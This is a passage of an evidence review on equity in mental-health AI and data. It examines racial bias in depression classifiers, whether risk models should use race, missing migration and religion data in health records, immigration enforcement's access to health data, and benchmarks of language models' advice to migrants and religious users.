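Datasets of social media posts rarely record users' race, so Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) had to estimate it in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*. They studied two Twitter datasets, CLPsych with 950 users and Multitask with 2,800. Half the users in each were counted as depressed because, as in eRisk, they had stated a diagnosis. The researchers used a program that predicted each user's race from the words in their tweets with about 82% accuracy, and their main analysis kept only users whose race was predicted with more than 95% confidence.

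Aguirre and colleagues then combined the demographics of US Twitter users with national rates of depression to estimate what share of the datasets each group should have made up. White people and women were over-represented in both datasets. Hispanic users were the most under-represented group, and the training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men.

There were so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that the researchers merged them into one group, "people of color". They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged users who really are cases. A perfect score is 1. In CLPsych, the model scored 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. In Multitask, women of colour had the highest score of any group, 0.91, and men of colour had the lowest, 0.45.

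Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers generally do worse for people of colour, but the pattern reversed between datasets, so that conclusion is too simple. If the cause were how women of colour express depression, the larger dataset should show it too. The groups are so small that a handful of users may determine the score, and the guessed race labels add more noise. The safer conclusion is that performance was erratic for people of colour and steady for White users, which is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model.

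The researchers next tried changing the mix of users in Multitask.

| Users | F1, data as collected | F1, matched to US depression rates | F1, equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

(The middle column uses one of two national surveys. The other gave almost the same results.)

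Rebalancing the data narrowed the gap, but mostly by making the model worse for everyone else. When the groups were made equal in size, performance rose by 0.03 for men of colour and fell by 0.15 for White men. Much of that loss may come from having less data, since matching the size of a tiny group presumably means discarding many users from the others. Matching the national rates helped men of colour more, with a gain of 0.11.

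Another experiment supports collecting more data rather than rebalancing existing data. Aguirre and colleagues added users from each group to the training data in equal numbers until the smaller groups ran out, then kept adding users from the larger ones. Accuracy for the smaller groups continued to improve, so some signs of depression carry over between groups. But even with the same number of users from each group, errors stayed higher for people of colour.

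### Do the signs of depression differ?

One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that depressed people's language differs between groups. Many earlier studies found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. But Aguirre and colleagues found no difference in the use of first-person pronouns, including "we", between depressed and other users among people of colour in CLPsych, or among men of colour in Multitask.

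In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested this with a better design. They recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants stated their own race and filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, so the researchers did not have to guess race or depression. Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among White participants but not among Black participants, who used "I" more overall. Five clusters of negative words, on subjects such as worthlessness and not belonging, were also associated with depression only among White participants.

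Rai and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

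Under-representation cannot explain the weak results for Black users in the right-hand column. A model trained only on Black users' posts was no better at predicting Black users' scores than one trained only on White users' posts. Based on the squared correlations, the model trained on White users' posts accounts for about 15% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores among White users, but each model accounts for under 2% among Black users. Collecting more posts of the same kind might help, but these results give little reason to expect it to close the gap.

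Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone or speed of speech. De Freitas (2024) argues in a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, that the first explanation goes too far. Facebook is public, and people who face both racism and the stigma of mental illness have good reason to express their distress only in private. De Freitas adds that one of the study's language models was trained only on books and Wikipedia, and that Black Americans differ a great deal among themselves.

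The point about privacy is the strongest of these. The complaint about the older language model matters less, because simple word counts gave the same pattern. A test on private conversations with people whose race is known would settle the argument. The recorded health-plan calls that Karlin and colleagues analysed would have suited such a test, but they included no data on race.

### Should a model use a patient's race?

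Coley's models and the Florida PTSD model could both use race as a predictor, but the VA removed race and ethnicity from REACH VET in 2025.

The argument for including race is that it lets a model correct errors in calibration. In the Californian data, American Indian and Alaska Native patients had three times the average rate of suicide attempts. If diagnoses, past attempts and the other variables explain only part of that difference, a model without race will underestimate these patients' risk, and a clinic with a fixed cut-off will miss some who need help.

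The same correction pushes Black patients' scores down in Coley's data, where their recorded suicide rate was so low. A Black patient would then get a lower score than a White patient with an identical history. If the recorded rate is right, the lower score is accurate, but the clinic flags a smaller share of the Black patients who later die by suicide. If officials have misrecorded some of those suicides, the Black patient gets less help because of their errors. Coley told The Hospitalist that models built on health records rely on the assumption that the care people received in the past reflects what they needed.

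Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, measured how much including race changes a model's predictions. Their study covered emergency care in Boston, not mental health, but its design is good. They trained two models on about 263,000 visits to predict whether staff would admit the patient. The models were identical except that only one was given race. On held-out visits, the AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, so race added almost nothing to overall accuracy. Yet including race raised White patients' predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. When the researchers shuffled the race labels at random, these shifts almost disappeared.

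Those shifts moved the predictions toward what staff had actually done, which was to admit 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the rates differ. If Black and Hispanic patients arrived with milder problems that the data failed to capture, the model that includes race predicts need more accurately. If staff sent them home too often, the model repeats that mistake. The case against using race is therefore strongest when the model predicts a staff decision, such as an admission or a diagnosis. It is weaker for suicide attempts and deaths, which staff do not decide, though someone still has to record them correctly.

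Some evidence also favours using race. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* describes a model, trained on eleven years of a US national survey, that can give a risk factor a different weight in each group. It matched or beat separate models for each group and narrowed the gaps in performance, especially for small groups such as Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. That comparison shows a good way to use race, but does not show that using race is better than leaving it out. The study of undetermined deaths supports using race more directly, because race-specific training helped to find suicides among Black people that might otherwise have gone uncounted. However, Aguirre and colleagues found that adding demographic labels to their Twitter depression classifiers made no significant difference.

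A developer does not have to decide in advance whether a model should use race. Licoppe's method would also work for a suicide model. The developer would train it with and without race, then compare the two versions' calibration and sensitivity in each group at the cut-off the clinic will use.

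## Why are migrants and refugees hard to find in the data?

Many US health systems record race, so developers can test whether a model works equally well for Black and White patients. Few could run the same test for migration status (whether and how a person has moved to another country), because health records usually hold at most one or two details about it. People with the least secure status may have no health record.

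### One label, several facts

Migration status covers at least six facts: country of birth, time since arrival, legal status, reason for leaving, main language and need for an interpreter. For example, one woman born in Afghanistan may have come to England at the age of three and speak English at home, while another arrived eight months ago, is waiting for an asylum decision and needs an interpreter. If their records give only a country of birth, a model cannot distinguish between them.

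Each fact can affect a model differently. Language affects whether a questionnaire or speech model works at all. Legal status affects which services a person can use and whether they dare to use them. Time since arrival limits how much history a model has. Suicide models rely heavily on past diagnoses and attempts, but the second woman has only eight months of English records. If she attempted suicide in Kabul, her file looks the same as that of someone who never has.

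Australia's statistics bureau recognised the problem in 1999, when it replaced the single label "non-English speaking background" with separate variables. According to *Mental health research and evaluation in multicultural Australia*, these include country of birth, parents' countries of birth, year of arrival, proficiency in spoken English, first language and main language at home.

Services record ethnicity far more often than migration status, but it is a poor substitute because it doesn't show whether or why a patient migrated. A British-born grandchild of Pakistani migrants and a newly arrived Pakistani asylum seeker share an ethnic category. A Ukrainian refugee and a Polish dentist who has lived in Leeds for 20 years may also share one. If most patients in a category were born in Britain, a model's results for that category mainly reflect how well it works for them and could hide a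 failure among refugees.

### What the records hold

The best figures on completeness come from British general practice, not from mental health services. Axson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*, examined the records of 16.9 million patients registered at the time of the 2021–22 censuses. Only 3.65% had any code for country of birth, whereas earlier studies of the same databases found ethnicity for more than 80%. (The paper's table gives 0.98% and 1.31% for the two databases that make up the total, which cannot produce 3.65%. The second figure is probably a misprint for 4.31%.)

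Language was recorded more often, with a code for 42.92% of patients. The table compares the share of patients with a code for a language from outside the UK with the share of census respondents who gave such a language as their main one.

| | GP records | Census | Records as a share of census |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 4.60% | 9.14% | 50% |
| Scotland | 0.31% | 5.16% | 6% |
| Wales | 0.16% | 3.29% | 5% |
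| Northern Ireland | 0.17% | 4.24% | 4% |

A developer could therefore find perhaps half of these patients in England and almost none elsewhere. The software that practices use may explain part of the difference, since one of the two databases had a language code for 52% of patients and the other for 6%.

Axson and colleagues counted every patient without a country-of-birth code as born in the UK so that they could compare country of birth with the census. This is harmless in a descriptive study that discloses the assumption. But a developer who copied the rule would label about 96% of patients as UK-born without evidence, and would put any migrants among them in the comparison group.

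Interpreter codes are also incomplete. *Pre-pregnancy primary care and accident and emergency interactions among interpreter-users versus non-interpreter-users*, a study of GP records in England, could not identify which languages the women spoke because some codes record only that the patient needs an interpreter. Women who relied on a relative to translate counted as not using an interpreter.

England's specialist mental health services report to a national dataset. An archived specification, NHS England's *Mental Health Services Data Set*, includes ethnicity and preferred language in its patient demographics table, but not country of birth or year of arrival. A separate table records whether an overseas visitor has to pay for care, but this billing category would not show whether someone came to study or fled a war.

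Australia collects more data related to migration. The AIHW, the national health statistics agency, makes country of birth a mandatory field in a specification for specialised mental health services. Strategic Data's *PMHC 4.1.0*, which covers primary mental health care, also has a field for the main language spoken at home. In Western Australia, WA Health's *Mental Health Data Collection Data Dictionary* adds preferred language and need for an interpreter. Even mandatory fields can lack useful information, because staff can often enter a code for "not stated".

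*Screening and routine diagnosis of mental disorders among migrants in primary care* used routine records from Catalonia that gave country of birth and date of registration with the health system. The researchers had no data on legal status or length of stay, so they could not separate refugees, asylum seekers and undocumented migrants from each other or from people who had moved for work.

Some of the missing information may be in the clinicians' notes. A Scottish psychiatric unit for mothers and babies has a standard field for whether a patient needs an interpreter. When the field was blank, a psychiatrist searched the written notes, according to *Maternal ethnicity, severe perinatal mental illness and involuntary admission*. This works for one unit's admissions, but for millions of records someone would need to automate the search and then check that it worked equally well for each group.

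### Where people drop out

A service's records include only people who have registered with it. *Barriers to mental health care utilization among internally displaced persons* describes gaps in these records in Georgia. The health ministry received data only from clinics in the state programme, so it missed patients treated by donor-funded organisations. One official did not know whether patients in 2008 and 2009 had registered under their real names, or which disorders some 80,000 recorded visits were for. The study concludes that official data probably underestimate mental illness among internally displaced people, by an unknown amount.

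Others register but avoid mental health care. *Immigrants Psychopathology* cites a review, mainly of European studies, that found immigrants use health care less than native populations, despite being prone to mental health problems. It also cites a Norwegian study in which specialist mental health services reached too few immigrants, especially young people and those who had come to work. A model trained on those services' records would learn least about these two groups.

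In Malaysia, migrants have a stronger reason to stay away. *Moving towards culturally competent health systems for migrants?* reports that psychiatric illness is grounds for deportation there, and that incoming migrant workers must be screened for it. The health ministry had developed a detailed screening tool, but doctors found it impractical across a language barrier and described judging workers by their behaviour, dress and manner instead. A "healthy" label from that process is weak evidence of a worker's mental state.

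Language also keeps people out of research. The English census figure of 9.14% is a rough upper limit on the share of people an English-only trial could exclude, since many of the people it counts speak English well. People can also be excluded after recruitment, as when Karlin and colleagues removed the calls in other languages. *The experiences of minority language users in health and social care research*, a 2024 review, suggests bilingual recruiters as one remedy.

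Migrants who do take part may answer questions that nobody has tested on people like them. The Catalan researchers, for example, acknowledge that no one had validated their screening questions.

Finally, people who move often are hard to follow. In Axson's data, follow-up ends when a patient leaves the practice. Suppose 1,000 refugees visit a doctor and 100 of them attempt suicide in the following year, but 300 move away before any of the attempts. If movers and stayers have the same risk, the practice's records will contain 70 attempts. A developer who labels everyone else "no attempt" will teach the model a risk of 7% instead of 10%. Leaving out the movers would correct the estimate in this example, but if moving raises the risk, the estimate will still be too low.

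A patient who moves can also appear in the data as two people. *User guidance Mental Health Services Data Set (MHSDS) v6.0* (Webb, 2026), which covers England's mental health dataset, states that services may submit records for patients without a verified NHS number, but that reports which link records may leave these patients out. The alternative is the local number that each service gives its own patients. An asylum seeker without a verified NHS number who moves from Leeds to Bristol could therefore be recorded as two patients, each with only part of the person's history.

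### What population registers add

The Nordic countries give each resident a personal number, which lets researchers link health records to a register of the whole population. Researchers can then count the residents who never came to a clinic, which they can't do from the clinic's records alone.

Suppose a region's clinics treat 60 refugees and 600 native-born people for psychosis. To compare the rates, researchers also need to know the size of each group. If the population register lists 20,000 refugees and 600,000 native-born residents, the rates are 300 and 100 per 100,000. If the register also held date of arrival and grounds for residence, researchers could compare refugees with other migrants, which the Catalan team could not do.

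The scoping review *What do register-based studies tell us about migrant mental health?* adds that researchers do not lose participants selectively when their data cover everyone, and that the samples are large enough to analyse separate groups of migrants. The review also mistakenly credits large samples with fewer false positives. The chosen significance threshold sets that rate, whereas a larger sample reduces the risk of missing a real difference, which matters more for small groups.

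According to the review, the physicians' diagnoses recorded in registers are more valid than self-reports. But physicians can diagnose only the people they see. The review's example of near-complete data is autism in Stockholm, where all children have mandatory developmental assessments. Adults have no equivalent check for depression. If refugees seek help less often, a register will show a low rate of treated depression among them, which researchers could mistake for good health. Undocumented migrants may not be in the population register.

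### Tests of AI with migrants and refugees

There is little evidence on migrants and refugees. Park and colleagues found only a few studies. Later work on language models has touched on displacement and nationality, but none of the three studies below tested how well a mental health system served migrant patients.

The largest study is *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 400 short messages from fictional people whose options are limited by circumstances such as statelessness, displacement or visa rules, and gave them to 15 language models. These fictional writers never state the constraint. In one message, a doctoral student in the United States must choose between attending her father's burial and finishing her degree, because a travel ban would prevent her from returning. A reply that overlooks the ban may suggest applying for an emergency visa.

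One of the 15 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also scored all the replies from 1 to 5. All 15 scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for suggesting something the person could do, where scores were 24% lower on average. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for feasible advice, but only 3.08 for safety. A low safety score means that following the advice could lead to injury, arrest or punishment by the person's family or community.

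Law and legal status were the main constraint in 236 of the messages, and another 47 were about coercion by traffickers, gangs or officials. The models scored higher for feasible advice on the legal messages, averaging 2.99, than on the coercion messages, where they averaged 2.25. This may be because laws are easier to learn from text than the threats a person lives under.

*HearsayBench* covers general advice, but some of its failures resemble bad therapy. Models told a child in debt bondage to practise mindfulness and communicate clearly with his father. All 400 messages are in English, and people from the regions concerned checked 200 of them. The advice was often unsafe for these fictional users, but the test can't measure how much worse it was than the advice other people get, because it has no matching messages from people without constraints such as debt bondage.

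In *Assessing GPT's Bias Towards Stigmatized Social Groups*, Kashif and Patel (2025) asked three older OpenAI models how willing they would be to rent a room to, work with or live near an American or a North Korean with depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. They used 120 prompts with a scale from 0 (definitely willing) to 3 (definitely unwilling), then another 120 with the scale reversed. The models were less favourable to North Koreans on both scales, but the gap depended heavily on the scale used, and for GPT-4o it was 0.17 points on the first and 1.80 on the second.

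If a model answers consistently, its averages on the two scales should add up to 3. GPT-4o's added up to 3.13 for North Koreans but 4.77 for Americans, which means it was mostly unwilling to accept Americans on one scale and mostly willing on the other. The unwilling answers suggest almost no bias against North Koreans, while the willing answers suggest a great deal. Every prompt also mentioned a mental illness, so the study cannot show whether illness made the bias worse. The prompts did not mention asylum or visas, so the study tested nationality rather than migration status.

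The third study concerns refugees directly, but as a research topic. In *Harnessing AI Agents to Advance Research on Refugee Child Mental Health*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Arora (2025) built two systems that search documents before answering questions. They tested the systems with 16 PDF files and 50 questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The better system scored 0.91 for relevance. It may be useful to a policy researcher, but the score doesn't show that a chatbot can help a refugee child.

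### Health data and immigration enforcement

Some migrants have reason to fear that a health record will lead immigration officers to them. *Access to healthcare for overseas visitors* (2024), guidance from the BMA, the doctors' union, describes a January 2017 agreement in England. Under it, NHS Digital, then the health service's data body, gave the Home Office patients' demographic details to trace suspected immigration offenders. In May 2018 the government restricted this to people who faced deportation over serious crimes or posed a risk to the public. It expected the change to rule out about 95% of the earlier requests.

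NHS Digital then agreed to withdraw completely from the arrangement after a legal challenge by the Migrants' Rights Network, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *NHS Digital ends agreement to share migrant patient data with Home Office*. The network had argued, among other things, that the agreement left migrants too scared to use health services they were entitled to.

In 2026 the Home Office was still adding its reference number, visa dates and charging status to the NHS's national database of patients, according to *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026). NHS staff may use this information only to decide whether to charge for care. England therefore holds some of the migration data that its mental health dataset lacks, but researchers cannot simply reuse it. *Medical Records*, another written answer from Ahmed (2026) that April,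 states that a separate system, the NHS Federated Data Platform, holds no information on immigration status.

The American dispute, which is larger and unresolved, concerns Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Copper Courier reported that a July 2025 agreement gave the Department of Homeland Security daily access to the personal data of all 79 million people enrolled. More than 20 states sued, and in August a federal judge temporarily blocked the use of those states' data. The US District Court's *CA v. HHS Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025) found that using the data for immigration enforcement threatened to disrupt Medicaid significantly, and that there was no indication the agencies had considered this disruption.

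In December the judge allowed Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to receive some details about immigrants without lawful status, such as their home addresses. LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January officials sent ICE far more than the order allowed, including a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. ICE passed data to Palantir, a company whose software shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. Palantir says it has deleted the file. In July ICE found that half a dozen of its users still had copies.

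The government agreed on 30 April 2026 to pause its use of 22 states' Medicaid data, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). On 3 September the judge barred ICE from having the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to negotiate protection for others whose permission to stay is temporary.

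These cases show that the fear is reasonable, but not how many people avoid care because of it. The BMA notes that asylum seekers may already distrust the authorities after abuse by the state at home, and may be reluctant to give the NHS personal information. Health records would be a poor way to measure the effect, because diagnoses among migrants would fall if frightened patients stopped coming, just as they would if migrants' mental health improved.

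## What happens when faith is not recorded?

NHS Talking Therapies does not require its services to record patients' religion. Two earlier studies of how outcomes vary by religion lacked this information for 45% to 60% of patients. Five London services made recording religion compulsory, and researchers who analysed their data found a large gap in recovery that ethnicity data would have partly hidden.

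### Recovery in five London services

*Psychological Therapy Outcomes and Engagement in People of Different Religions* (Shafan-Azhar, Suh and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) used data from Barnet, Enfield, Haringey, Redbridge, and Barking and Dagenham. It covered patients referred between 2011 and 2020 who had at least two treatment sessions. Of these 75,058 patients, 93.4% had a recorded religion, which left 70,098 for the analysis.

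| | Muslim | No religion | Christian | Other religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,350 | 27,126 | 24,217 | 8,405 |
| Average PHQ-9 score at start | 17.0 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| Average GAD-7 score at start | 15.0 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Reliable recovery | 31.7% | 46.9% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Reliable improvement | 57.4% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| Dropped out | 37.0% | 32.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
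| Reliable recovery after adjustment | 39.4% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 44.0% |

The bottom row estimates how often each group would recover if the groups were alike in starting scores, diagnosis, waiting times, number of sessions, age, gender, ethnicity, deprivation, employment, long-term illness and medication, among other things. This adjustment reduces the gap between Muslims and the other groups from about 15 percentage points to between 5 and 7. After adjustment, the other groups' odds of recovering (the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering) were still 25% to 39% higher than those of Muslims.

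Muslims dropped out most often, but after adjustment they were slightly less likely to drop out than Christians or people with no religion. So the results don't support the idea that Muslims are less committed to therapy than similar patients of other backgrounds. Recovery rates rose in every group over the decade, and the gap narrowed but remained in 2018–2020.

### How starting scores affect recovery

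Part of the unadjusted gap comes from the rule that patients must finish below the cut-offs. On the PHQ-9, a patient who starts at 17, the Muslim average, has to lose 8 points to get below 10, while one who starts at 15, the Christian average, has to lose 6. On the GAD-7, a patient who starts at 15 has to lose 8 points and one who starts at 13 has to lose 6.

A developer who trains a model to predict reliable recovery would therefore give opposite labels to two such patients who both improved by 6 points. If one group tends to start therapy more severely ill, the model will predict that therapy works less well for that group, even if its members improve just as much as everyone else.

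The adjusted figures allow for this, because the statistical model includes each patient's starting scores. The cut-off may not fully explain the unadjusted figures either. Muslims were also about 8 to 9 percentage points less likely to achieve reliable improvement, which does not depend on finishing below the cut-off. A high starting score might even make reliable improvement easier, since it leaves more room for the score to fall.

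### The patients ethnicity data would miss

Muslims of White or "other" ethnicity were less likely to recover than patients with any other combination of religion and ethnicity, including Asian, Black and mixed-race Muslims and White patients who were not Muslim.

Ethnicity data alone would not have shown this, because Muslims made up only about 7% of the White patients. Suppose, with invented rates, that 25% of White Muslims recovered and 48% of other White patients did. The recovery rate for all White patients would be about 46%, close to the rate for non-Muslims. A developer checking a model's results by ethnicity would see nothing alarming.

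Ethnicity is also a poor guide to who is Muslim. A developer who used "Asian" as a substitute for "Muslim" would miss more than half of the Muslims in these data, and more than half of the people they selected would not be Muslim.

Shafan-Azhar and colleagues tried to explain the lower recovery rate among White Muslims using data from two of the services, which had collected nationality locally. Patients who gave their nationality as Turkish, Kurdish, Syrian, Iraqi, Albanian or Kosovan commonly described themselves as Muslim and as either White or of "other" ethnicity. Some may have been refugees, but the services do not routinely record refugee status or nationality. The lower rate could therefore reflect war, displacement or language as much as religion.

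### What the study cannot show about causes

The researchers had no data on how religious the patients were, whether therapists adapted treatment to their patients' faith, what religion the therapists were, or whether patients also had help from an imam or healer. Some of the gap could come from the questionnaires, because not every questionnaire had been validated in every language patients used, and none of the measurement tests described earlier compared religious groups.

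Muslim patients also faced disadvantages before therapy began. About 41% were unemployed, long-term ill or not seeking work, compared with 25% of patients with no religion. On average, Muslim patients waited 4.6 weeks for an assessment and another 10.9 for treatment, compared with 3.4 and 9.0 weeks for patients with no religion. The adjustment accounts for these factors only roughly. For example, a yes-or-no field for long-term illness doesn't distinguish mild asthma from advanced heart disease.

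Adjusting for the number of sessions attended could also hide some of the harm. If a therapist's lack of interest in a patient's faith leads the patient to attend fewer sessions, the missed sessions are part of that harm, but the adjustment compares the patient only with others who attended equally few. Everyone in the study had at least two sessions, so the results don't cover people who left after one or never sought help.

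### Other faiths

There is much less evidence on smaller religious groups. In the London data, Buddhist, Hindu, Jewish and Sikh patients all had better outcomes than Muslim patients before adjustment. After adjustment, Muslim patients were still less likely to recover than each of these groups except Jewish patients. The groups were too small for the researchers to test whether results varied by ethnicity.

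The pattern may differ elsewhere. Cambridgeshire Insight's *Religion*, a local statistics page, gives recovery rates of 39% each for Muslims, Jews and Sikhs in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in 2022–23, compared with an average of 46%. But some religious groups there had fewer than 100 people finishing treatment, and the margin of error for a group of 100 would be about 10 points, which is larger than the 7-point difference from the average.

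The same page cites a national survey from 2016–18 in which 11.5% of Sikhs had probable mental ill-health, compared with 18.2% of Christians and 18.9% of people with no religion. The figures are adjusted for age, sex, region and broad ethnic group. Belonging to a minority faith is therefore not always associated with worse mental health, though the survey used a questionnaire, so the results could reflect differences in how people answer.

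### Do only 2.6% of Muslims complete treatment?

In Britain, Centre for Mental Health's *Muslim Mental Health Fact Sheet* (2023) gives much starker figures, which it attributes to NHS Digital. It states that only 2.6% of the 45,999 Muslims referred to NHS Talking Therapies in 2021–22 finished treatment, compared with 18.4% of Christians and 38.9% of people with no religion.

Later writers disagree on what the 2.6% is a percentage of. *Therapy without faith* (Islam and Chadwick, 2025) applies it to Muslim service users. *YAQIN* (Zaraket and Mougenot, 2026) applies it to Muslim clients in one passage and to all of the nearly 3.8 million Muslims in England in another. The second version cannot be right, because 2.6% of 3.8 million is about 99,000, more than twice the number referred. Hyphen's *Young Muslims often don’t seek mental health support* (April 2026) repeated the figure as a completion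 rate.

National totals suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Muslims accounted for 2.6% of everyone who completed treatment. NHS England's *Psychological Therapies, Annual report on the use of IAPT services, 2021-22* counts 1.81 million referrals and 664,087 completed courses of treatment. The two readings of the 2.6% have very different implications:

| | If 2.6% of referred Muslims completed | If Muslims were 2.6% of all who completed |
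|---|---|---|
| Muslims completing treatment | about 1,200 | about 17,300 |
| As a share of Muslims referred | 2.6% | 38% |
| National figure for comparison | 37% | 37% |

On the first reading, about as many Muslims completed treatment in a year in all of England as the five London services alone averaged. On the second, Muslims made up 2.5% of referrals and 2.6% of completions, so they completed treatment about as often as everyone else. The percentages for Muslims, Christians and people with no religion also add up to only 60%, which makes sense if the total includes other religions and many patients whose religion was not recorded.

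This is an inference from totals that cover slightly different sets of referrals, and only the original NHS breakdown by religion could confirm it. But 2.6% is too implausible as a completion rate to be quoted as one. The difference matters to developers because 1,200 patients across England would provide few Muslim outcomes to learn from, while 17,300 would provide plenty.

"Completed" is also a generous term. *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report* (Moller, Ryans and colleagues, 2019) notes that it means attending at least two sessions, and that 60% of all referrals that ended in 2017–18 did not meet even that standard. The paper also reports national recovery rates of 40.3% for Muslims and 54.5% for Christians that year. These are among the earlier results with much missing data on religion, but they show a difference in the same direction as the London study.

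(The 54.5% has had its own mishap. alHarbi, Farrand and Laidlaw (2023), in *Understanding the beliefs and attitudes towards mental health problems*, attribute it to Jains.)

### When faith is left out of therapy

A service can record a patient's religion and still ignore it in treatment. Islam and Chadwick interviewed 25 Muslims in Britain, 15 of whom had received NHS therapy. One participant coped by praying five times a day but didn't tell the therapist for fear of seeming extreme. Another stopped mentioning Islam after the therapist rolled her eyes and changed the subject.

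The researchers recruited only people who felt that a therapist had minimised or excluded their religion, so the interviews cannot show how common this is. In a survey of young British Muslims cited by Centre for Mental Health, some felt judged or dismissed as Muslims in formal counselling, but respondents overall thought mainstream counselling had helped to some extent.

Islam (2026) used the same interviews in *Perceived barriers and pathways to religious inclusion* to examine why participants thought this had happened. They mentioned therapists who knew little about Islam or were afraid of causing offence. Six blamed structured treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which they felt left no room for faith. Some were tired of teaching the therapist about their religion while also discussing their problems. They wanted therapists to bring up religion themselves.

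This kind of silence would also affect AI systems that learn from therapy transcripts. If patients hide how they use prayer to cope, the session transcripts will not show it, even if the patients' files list a religion. A model trained on such transcripts would learn that faith seldom comes up in therapy, and adding more transcripts of the same kind would not correct that.

Some barriers arise before anyone meets a therapist. alHarbi and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of Muslims in several countries and found that some people explain mental illness as possession by jinn (spirits), a test from God or a sign of weak faith. A few British participants saw asking for psychological help as a rejection of God. In one British study, 80% of participants believed in jinn as a cause of mental illness, compared with 17% in a Saudi study. But the British study had only 111 participants, and alHarbi and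 colleagues judged its sample unrepresentative, so the contrast is weak evidence about British Muslims in general. Language and restrictions on women attending alone also kept some people away.

### Do language models bring up religion?

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested how often language models mention religion when asked for everyday advice in questions that do not mention it. One question is "How can I get over my depression?" and others concern grief, forgiveness, marriage and purpose.

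The researchers began with 343 questions, most of them adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. They asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect an answer to mention religion, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They then kept the 150 questions where people's expectations differed most from the models' behaviour. Another language model checked the answers of 27 models to these questions and gave full credit for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in 12 mentioned religion.

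That figure exaggerates the general problem because the researchers selected the questions on which the models fell furthest short. People's average rating across the original 343 questions was about 3, or "maybe", which does not show a clear demand for religious advice. The scoring also looks strict in places. For example, the paper presents an answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" as having no religious content.

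Wingate and colleagues conclude that religion appears more often in models' answers to abstract questions than to practical ones, but their results are inconsistent. They list grief and happiness among the higher-scoring themes in one passage and among the lowest-scoring in another. It is safer to conclude that religion was rare in the answers on every theme.

### Do models support a user's faith?

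A model can mention a user's religion without giving advice that fits it. Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) wrote 555 dilemmas for *FaithfulBench*, covering eight traditions: Sunni Islam, Roman Catholicism, Eastern Christianity, Protestantism, Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism and, as a comparison, secular philosophy. They gave each dilemma to five models in three ways: with no information about the user's faith, with one line stating that the user was a practising member of the tradition, and with a page of guidance on how to counsel such a person.

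After the model's first answer, the user pushed back, for example by insisting or by asking it to leave religion aside. Two language models then scored the conversation from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). The table shows the average score across the eight traditions after this pushback.

| Model | Faith not stated | One line | One-page guide |
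|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

When the models were not told the user's faith, they scored an average of +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 for Roman Catholicism and Sunni Islam. With the guide, the averages rose to +0.85 and +0.71. Most of the difference between traditions therefore came from missing information about the user rather than from an inability to give suitable advice. The single line improved first answers, but the models partly retracted about one in six correct answers when users pressed them.

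A high score means that an answer is loyal to a tradition, not necessarily that it is good mental health care. In one dilemma, a practising Catholic had to decide about assisted dying for a terminally ill father. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave an answer in line with Catholic teaching and scored +1. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside and give the sensible answer, it did so and scored −1. Many counsellors would say that it had simply respected the user's request.

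No human raters scored the conversations, and one of the two judges was also one of the models being tested. Experts checked samples from three of the eight sets of dilemmas, but they were part of the team, not independent reviewers. The sets also differ in size and content, so the Sunni and Catholic scores may be lower partly because their dilemmas are harder or their marking is stricter.

### Do models favour some faiths over others?

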